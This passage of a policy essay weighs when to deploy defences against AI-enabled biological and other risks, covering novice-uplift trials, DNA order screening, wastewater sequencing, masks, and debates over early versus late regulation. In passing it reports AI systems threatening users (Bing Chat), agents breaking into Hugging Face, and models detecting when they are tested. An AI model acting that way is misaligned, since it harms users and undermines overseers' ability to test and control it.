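With safeguards, the 1.25 percent risk fell to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. But the safeguards included a ban on open weights for leading models, as well as protection against jailbreaks and a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen orders.

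Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. An agency that relied on the median forecast would have planned for AI to reach this level more than five years later than it did.

### What happened in the laboratory

A model that passes a test may not be able to help a beginner do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without misuse classifiers, and half had only the internet. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

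Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected many more successes. With so few, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

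The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely but are compatible with both no effect and a doubling.

The effect was small partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials and beginners could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations and also found frequent wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This matters for planning because newer models may make fewer mistakes. If the main obstacle were manual skill, more accurate written advice would help much less.

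The result surprised most of the 77 people whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed, but 5 percent did. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40 percent. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

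### Why the evidence disagrees

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI began treating a product as High in biology in July 2025. That same summer, participants in the trial used Opus 4 and OpenAI's models with no significant effect on the main outcome. These results are compatible because the developers asked whether they could exclude a danger, while the trial measured how much a particular group of beginners achieved in eight weeks. The trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer.

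The trial is also old. It took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running, according to a post by one of its organisers for METR (2026). The results appeared six months after the last session. If open-weight models trail leading ones by about as much in biology as in cyber, people could download models as good as those in the trial around the time the results appeared.

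Planners therefore need to define significant help before they can forecast when AI will provide it. One workable definition is a repeat trial result in which 25 percent of beginners succeed with AI and 5 percent succeed without it. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said such a result would raise their estimate of epidemic risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They did not expect it by 2030, but forecasters in the earlier survey predicted that AI would reach its test results later than it did, so a cautious agency should also plan for an early date. The early, middle and late planning dates used here are the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035.

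### Delay, detect, defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (November 2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic on their own. He wanted governments to delay misuse while they built systems that reliably detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections.

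The three parts take effect in that order, but they have to start together. Suppose attackers would get significant help in four years, delaying measures can push that back to seven, and defences take six years to build. Defences started now will be ready a year before they are needed, but if work on them waits until the delaying measures are in place in year 2, they will be a year late.

Governments can delay misuse partly by restricting dangerous research. In July 2026 the White House limited federal funding for high-risk biology, though the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy itself says Congress must act to stop all such work. Controlling who can buy synthetic DNA is more important.

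### Screening DNA orders

Almost anyone who wants to engineer a dangerous virus needs DNA made to order. A supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) finds that the technology is largely ready: free software does the comparison, and in one study AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. Leading suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but many others don't screen them. IFP had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions.

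Getting every supplier to screen DNA orders is taking much longer than building the software. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new federal rules, due that August. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the White House issued the rules on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and they take full effect in October 2027. That is about 29 months after the order.

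The new policy is stricter than the one it replaces. People with federal funding for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. New benchtop machines, which print DNA in the lab, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

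But the policy does not cover private buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes other doubts that some experts have. Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it does not bind owners of machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that NIST, the standards agency, has a lot to do quickly and no assured funding. Delays have happened before. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) found that guidance for an October 2026 screening deadline still had not appeared 11 days beforehand.

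Congress could extend the duty to screen to every American supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has its own bill. Leaders of AI companies and prominent biologists have called for such a law in an *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills early in the session that starts in January 2027, with rules due a year after enactment. If Congress acts in March 2027, the rules take a year, and suppliers then get 11 months to comply, as under the federal policy, every American supplier would be screening by about February 2029.

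Other countries are at earlier stages. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, and New Zealand has a bill. In August 2026, British ministers were considering replacing voluntary guidance with a legal duty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

### How many suppliers have to screen?

IFP's target is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. In its model, screening does little until coverage passes 50 to 60 percent, because an attacker can easily find a supplier that doesn't check. Of the companies that supply gene-length DNA, about 25 percent are American, 11 percent are in the European Union and 33 percent are Chinese. Even perfect American and EU laws would cover only 36 percent of suppliers. Adding China would bring the total to 69 percent, and suppliers elsewhere that screen voluntarily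 might make up the rest of the target.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls for screening to be on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks, and warns that a single lax supplier could defeat the whole system. IFP disagrees with that warning, citing LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. LoJack greatly reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas police eventually trace car thieves because they steal repeatedly.

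American rules may also have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers will screen to keep access to the US market, and IFP found a German company that had adopted a better screening tool to sell to customers with US grants. IFP's plan comes from staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that restated the 2030 targets in Monrad and colleagues' *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). An outside check of their model would be useful.

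Screening software also needs upkeep. In 2025, researchers showed that it could miss some AI-redesigned proteins. Screening companies sent out fixes before the researchers published, but Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that someone has to keep paying for such work.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Most wastewater tests look for viruses that scientists already know. To find a new one, a laboratory has to use *untargeted sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. The method works, but a new virus makes up such a small part of the sample that the laboratory has to sequence a lot of material, and keep doing so even in years when no new virus appears.

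The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began its national wastewater system in September 2020 and was publishing results from more than 400 sites by February 2022. That took 17 months in an emergency, for one known virus. Untargeted sequencing is at the pilot stage. SecureBio runs it on wastewater from several American cities, and in 2024 the British government announced plans to extend a similar hospital test for patients with severe lung infections to up to 30 sites. A national sequencing network would probably take two to three years if the money were available.

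If infections double every five days, a network that detects a virus when one person in 10,000 has caught it gives about 33 days more warning than one that detects it at one in 100. Health agencies will use that time best if they have agreed in advance what they will do when an alarm is raised, as the Red Cross does for floods.

### Protecting people before there is a vaccine

Good masks already exist, so the obstacles are money and storage. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1 percent of what officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The government had not replaced many of the masks it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments bought far more in 2020 and 2021, but many disposable masks last only about five years in storage, so that stock is now at or past its limit. Reusable respirators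 last longer, and a country needs fewer of them. An agency could probably equip essential workers in one to two years.

Making air cleaner takes longer. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues) counts cleaner air among the main defences, along with masks people can trust. Ventilation and filters are mature technologies, but *far-UV* lamps, whose light inactivates microbes and barely penetrates skin, are newer. In a 2022 test in a room-sized chamber, they cut airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. Their long-term safety and the ozone they produce still need more study, and manufacturers make few of them.

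In 2023, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, took about six months to write a standard for reducing airborne infection, but few building owners have to follow it. If owners upgrade only when their equipment wears out after 20 years, half of all buildings will still have the old equipment after a decade. An agency could put portable filters in hospitals and care homes within months.

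### Vaccines and treatments

British regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine on December 2, 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready for use within 100 days of recognising a new threat.

These figures measure the response after an outbreak begins, but preparation takes years. The Covid-19 developers moved so fast because others had already spent years studying related viruses and developing the manufacturing methods. Funding can also stop. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been quickest in 2020. Manufacture and distribution add to the wait. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of Covid-19 vaccine.

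Treatments can arrive sooner if an existing drug works. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest Covid-19 patients. The first antiviral pill designed for the disease was not available until late 2021.

Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If 100 people are infected at the start and infections double every five days, about 100 million people will have caught the virus by day 100. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling to every ten days, about 100,000 will have. A fast vaccine therefore depends on measures like these, which take longer to set up and have to be in place beforehand.

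### Which work has to start now?

The table counts back from the three planning dates. The DNA figure follows from the proposed legislative timetable, and the others are rough estimates that assume steady funding.

| Defence | Lead time | Latest start if help comes by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by all US DNA suppliers | 26 months | October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2033 |
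| Masks for essential workers | 2 years | End of 2025 | End of 2028 | End of 2033 |
| National sequencing network | 3 years | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | End of 2032 |
| Capacity for vaccines and treatments in 100 days | 5 years or more | End of 2022 | End of 2025 | End of 2030 |
| Cleaner air in most public buildings | 10 years | End of 2017 | End of 2020 | End of 2025 |

As of December 2026, work on cleaner air in buildings is overdue even for the late date. For the middle date, vaccine capacity is also overdue, but work on the sequencing network could start a year from now and still finish in time. For the early date everything is overdue, so an agency should begin with whatever will shorten the exposed period most. DNA screening and masks would arrive about a year late, and cleaner air nine years late. Half a stockpile of masks would also protect half the workers, whereas a screening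 law protects nobody until it is complete.

An agency that thinks being late is much worse than being early should use the early column. Masks, sequencing and clean air also help against natural outbreaks, so they would probably pass the no-regret test. DNA screening does little against natural outbreaks, but it is cheap. IFP cites an estimate for Britain of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

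### Can model safeguards buy enough time?

There is a reasonable case that biodefences can be ready in time. Classifiers already work, cost little, and protect the strongest models, which give the most help. Beginners with unprotected models still struggled in the laboratory, so the physical difficulty of the work also gives defenders more time. The specialists in the 2025 survey thought safeguards on models and DNA orders could remove most of the added risk.

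However, their estimate assumed closed weights. In its post, METR accepts that a company may release a model before a trial has results, but only if the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which rules out open-weight models. Removing dangerous material from training data would help, but only if every developer of strong open-weight models did it.

Suppose a closed model first gives significant help at the end of 2027, and open-weight models catch up four to seven months later, as in cyber. Model safeguards would hold until some time between April and July 2028. American DNA suppliers would not all be screening until February 2029, leaving a gap of roughly seven to ten months, compared with about 14 months without model safeguards. The safeguards are worth having, but they delay attackers by months while the other defences take years to put in place, so society-wide defence is more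 urgent. Congress could close most of this gap by giving the Commerce Department six months to write the rules instead of a year, and suppliers less time to comply.

All this assumes that the early date is right. Governments could check that for less than it would cost to build any of these defences. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model to such a trial is straightforward, according to METR's post. The next trial should include the strongest open-weight model as well as closed ones.

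## What does it cost to act too early or too late?

A company that adds a safeguard too early can often measure the drawbacks within weeks, for example by counting the harmless requests it refuses. Acting too late could, at worst, lead to an epidemic or a theft unlike any before, so planners can only estimate the damage. A planner who considers only measured effects will therefore tend to add safeguards too late.

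| Timing | Cost | Evidence so far | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Legitimate use blocked | Anthropic's newest classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic | Well, at one company |
| Early | Staff and computing power diverted | OpenAI's monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it covered | Computing only |
| Early | Large firms favoured | Fixed costs weigh more on small firms | Poorly |
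| Early | Wrong rule fixed in law | The EU's computing threshold | Forecasts of how many models it will cover |
| Early | Credibility spent | Critics cite GPT-2 against later warnings | Poorly |
| Late | Irreversible harm | Experts' estimates of epidemic risk | Forecasts only |
| Late | Unsafe copies in circulation | Leaked and downloaded models | Copies observed, harm not counted |
| Late | Hurried regulation after an accident | Laws passed after other emergencies | Poorly |

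Rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $20 million in revenue spends 10 percent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.01 percent. The EU's Code of Practice allows small companies to be excused from some reporting. This helps them compete, but small companies can also release dangerous models.

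Acting too late has already left unsafe copies of AI models in people's hands. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days, so any protection planned for later would have come too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can misuse image generators trained on nudity to make intimate pictures of others without their consent. The EU's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make such pictures can stop companies from offering these tools, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have.

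Legislators who act after a disaster may also write worse rules. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with its supposedly temporary surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. AI has not caused an accident on that scale. But Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that US lawmakers were proposing a "kill switch" for AI models soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

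### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes how the company released four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, and looked for misuse between releases.

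OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 online, but these people seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and the discussions had declined by May. The staff could not rule out that governments or sophisticated criminals were using the model undetected. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers believed GPT-2's news articles nearly as often as those of the *New York Times*, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

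A group at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*.

Critics doubted OpenAI's motives from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academics who worked on language were largely negative, and that some saw no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. Vanya Cohen, who had helped make the Brown copy, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI was slowing down research on countermeasures, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. Defenders valued withholding the model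 more as practice for future cases than as protection against GPT-2 itself. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and had to create them because none existed.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove the critics right, because we would also see none if the delay had worked. A similar model had already been public without obvious harm before OpenAI released its own, which is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI's fear may also have been early rather than baseless. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026 the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, although systematic data on how common it was remained limited.

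Delaying the full release of GPT-2 did little harm, because researchers could use the smaller versions while they waited. The damage to credibility may have been greater. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* called it the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that some of the same people were involved in both decisions, and described their method over seven years as "scare, hype, release".

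Anthropic had much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. It also quotes the developer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution was justified this time. A false alarm therefore gives critics an argument, but it doesn't necessarily discredit the next warning, especially if that warning comes with results others can check.

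### A legal threshold that is going out of date

The AI Act's computing threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a clearer case of a rule set too early. In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the warning. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence, and that 45 to 148 will exceed a threshold ten times as high. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore only about halve the number of models covered, and that number would keep growing. The EU could instead set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. That would keep the threshold near the frontier, but a company could no longer be sure in advance whether a planned model would be covered, because that would depend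 on the size of its rivals' training runs.

The chairs suggested that the European Commission could raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest their classification, add measures of capability, or announce that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models. In October the European Commission (2025) published six outside studies on how to classify models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposed regular reviews of the threshold. Another study, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggested counting how many people use a model. The studies do not represent the Commission's own position.

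By April 2026, nine months after the chairs' warning, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Procedure alone does not explain the delay. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold itself when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Postponing the duties for high-risk uses took a full legislative process, yet the EU did it in only eight months.

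The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This would reduce the practical burden of the old threshold. But companies behind the frontier would still have legal duties without knowing whether anyone would enforce them, and a cautious one would have to pay to comply anyway.

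### Why waiting makes control harder

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions whose mistakes they could detect early and correct easily, rather than count on better forecasts to solve the dilemma. For an AI developer, this favours a classifier that engineers can adjust over a feature that has to be built into chips.

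In a report with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They deliberately recommend no policy, so they don't say which mistake is worse.

Waiting may also produce less evidence about AI than Collingridge's argument suggests. The same report finds that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested. An official who postpones a decision until test results are clear may find them even less clear a year later.

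### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) build an economic model of part of this dilemma in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They assume that a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may be dangerous. If it is, the damage grows with the technology's productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it can't return to the old technology. Society learns about the danger over time.

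Suppose people start with a 20 percent belief that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster with 30 percent probability each year. If three years pass safely, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent:

0.2 × 0.7³ / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.

Society would regret irreversibly committing a sector to a new technology in the first year more than keeping it on the old one until the third. In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the best path is therefore gradual adoption that typically speeds up over time. If the damages are large and proportional to productivity, faster technological growth lowers the best rate of adoption, because a more productive technology can also do more damage.

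In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A general tax on the technology would help but usually not be enough, since mistakes are harder to undo in some sectors than in others. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best outcome might combine a tax with limits on particular sectors. For example, a regulator could let photo editors adopt a new AI system immediately but make electricity grid operators wait.

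The result depends on society learning while it waits. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans opposes a pause and prefers small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Gans (2024) also proposes changing institutions and infrastructure to make AI adoption easier to reverse. He has the better argument where harm appears in ordinary use and stays small, such as bad advice from a customer service model. His argument is much weaker for model weights, because one release is enough to spread them permanently.

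The model also concerns how fast businesses adopt a technology, not how fast laboratories develop it. Slower adoption would not protect against terrorists, who can use a dangerous AI system that no hospital or bank has adopted.

### Resilience instead of forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the forecasts as a basis for policy. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate them (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

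In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to respond. They also fear that strict limits on who may have powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so that a single failure could do more damage.

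The EU took nearly the opposite position in the Code's safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute text, signatories accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and agree to consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a planner should not buy an expensive safeguard because of one unreliable number. Their approach also suits measures that are worth taking under any forecast, such as patching and backups. But a health agency that can afford masks or a sequencing network, but not both, still has to judge which threat is likely to come first, and that judgment is a forecast even if nobody writes down a probability. Slow adoption by businesses also gives defenders less time than they suggest, because attackers can download a model on the day of its release.

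### Should rules wait for evidence?

Supporters of *evidence-based AI policy* want regulators to wait for strong evidence before making rules that are hard to undo. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers that year, argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The way the EU's threshold has aged supports their view, since legislators chose the number before they knew how many models it would cover.

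Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register a model, document its risks or report an incident. Weak evidence is a reason to pass these sooner, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures.

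They also warn that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect and didn't disclose them in the article. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The tobacco comparison is imperfect because the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, while the evidence on AI and biological weapons is still ambiguous.

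The distinction between the two kinds of rule is the most useful part of the reply. If a threshold covers too many models and requires only registration, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden Casper and colleagues consider practically negligible. The same error creates a greater burden under the EU's rules, because those companies must also test their models and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 is close to the reply's position.

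### Would a slowdown help rivals?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted outside evaluators inside the companies and a waiver from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Constantin notes that Europe had already written much of this into law. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and his side mainly argues that American limits would let China catch up.

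How much a rival gains depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Suppose an American developer is five months ahead, and a rule delays each of its new models by three months. If its rivals don't slow down, its lead falls to two months after the first delay, and after the second it is a month behind. One delay may therefore be acceptable even if a permanent rule is not. But rivals that depend on copying the leader's work would slow down too, and so gain less.

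Amodei also worries about rivals, so he wants companies and countries to coordinate. He and the government therefore disagree mainly about whether others would join a slowdown, and about how dangerous the next models will be if nobody slows down. A government can badly misjudge a rival's strength, as the missile gap showed. If the government wrongly believed that China was close behind, it would overestimate what it would lose by waiting.

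### What each view means for the start date

Each view implies a different planning quantile. None of these writers says how much worse it is to act a month late than a month early, so the ratios below are illustrative. The start dates use the earlier worked example, where the median forecast for crossing the threshold is month 24 and the lead time is 12 months.

| View | Measure | Late month compared with early month | Planning quantile | Start |
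|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Limits where adoption is irreversible | 9 times as bad | 10th | Three months ago |
| Casper and colleagues | Registration and reporting | 9 times as bad | 10th | Three months ago |
| Amodei | Limits on the pace of development | 3 times as bad | 25th | Month 2 |
| Collingridge | A safeguard that is easy to remove | 3 times as bad | 25th | Month 2 |
| Collingridge | A safeguard that is hard to remove | Equally bad | 50th | Month 12 |
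| Evidence-based policy | Binding limits on models | One third as bad | 75th | Month 37 |
| US government | Limits that slow American developers | One ninth as bad | 90th | Month 52 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | General resilience | Not based on a date | None | Now |

Much of the spread can come from the probability of severe harm. Suppose an idle safeguard costs $10 million a month, and an attack that it would have prevented costs $1 billion. A planner who thinks such an attack has a 9 percent chance of happening in each unprotected month expects to lose $90 million for each month of delay, and should use the 10th percentile of the forecast crossing date. A planner who puts the chance at 1 in 300 expects to lose about $3.3 million a month, and should use the 75th. The two start 40 months apart even though they agree on every cost and on the forecast.

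Acting too early costs less when regulators can correct a mistaken rule quickly. If the rule costs $10 million a month, amending it within three months limits the loss to $30 million. If the correction takes 63 months, as long as the EU took from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, the loss is $630 million. People who distrust early rules might therefore accept them sooner if someone had the power to change them quickly and a duty to do so by a fixed date.

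When to act depends partly on which mistakes can be reversed. A developer can switch off an unnecessary filter but can't recall stolen weights, so it should accept more false alarms about theft than about a harm it can repair. Competition with rivals matters only for measures that slow a country's own developers. An official who fears losing the lead to China could use the forecast's 90th-percentile date for limiting training and its 10th-percentile date for stockpiling masks, because buying masks doesn't help China catch up.
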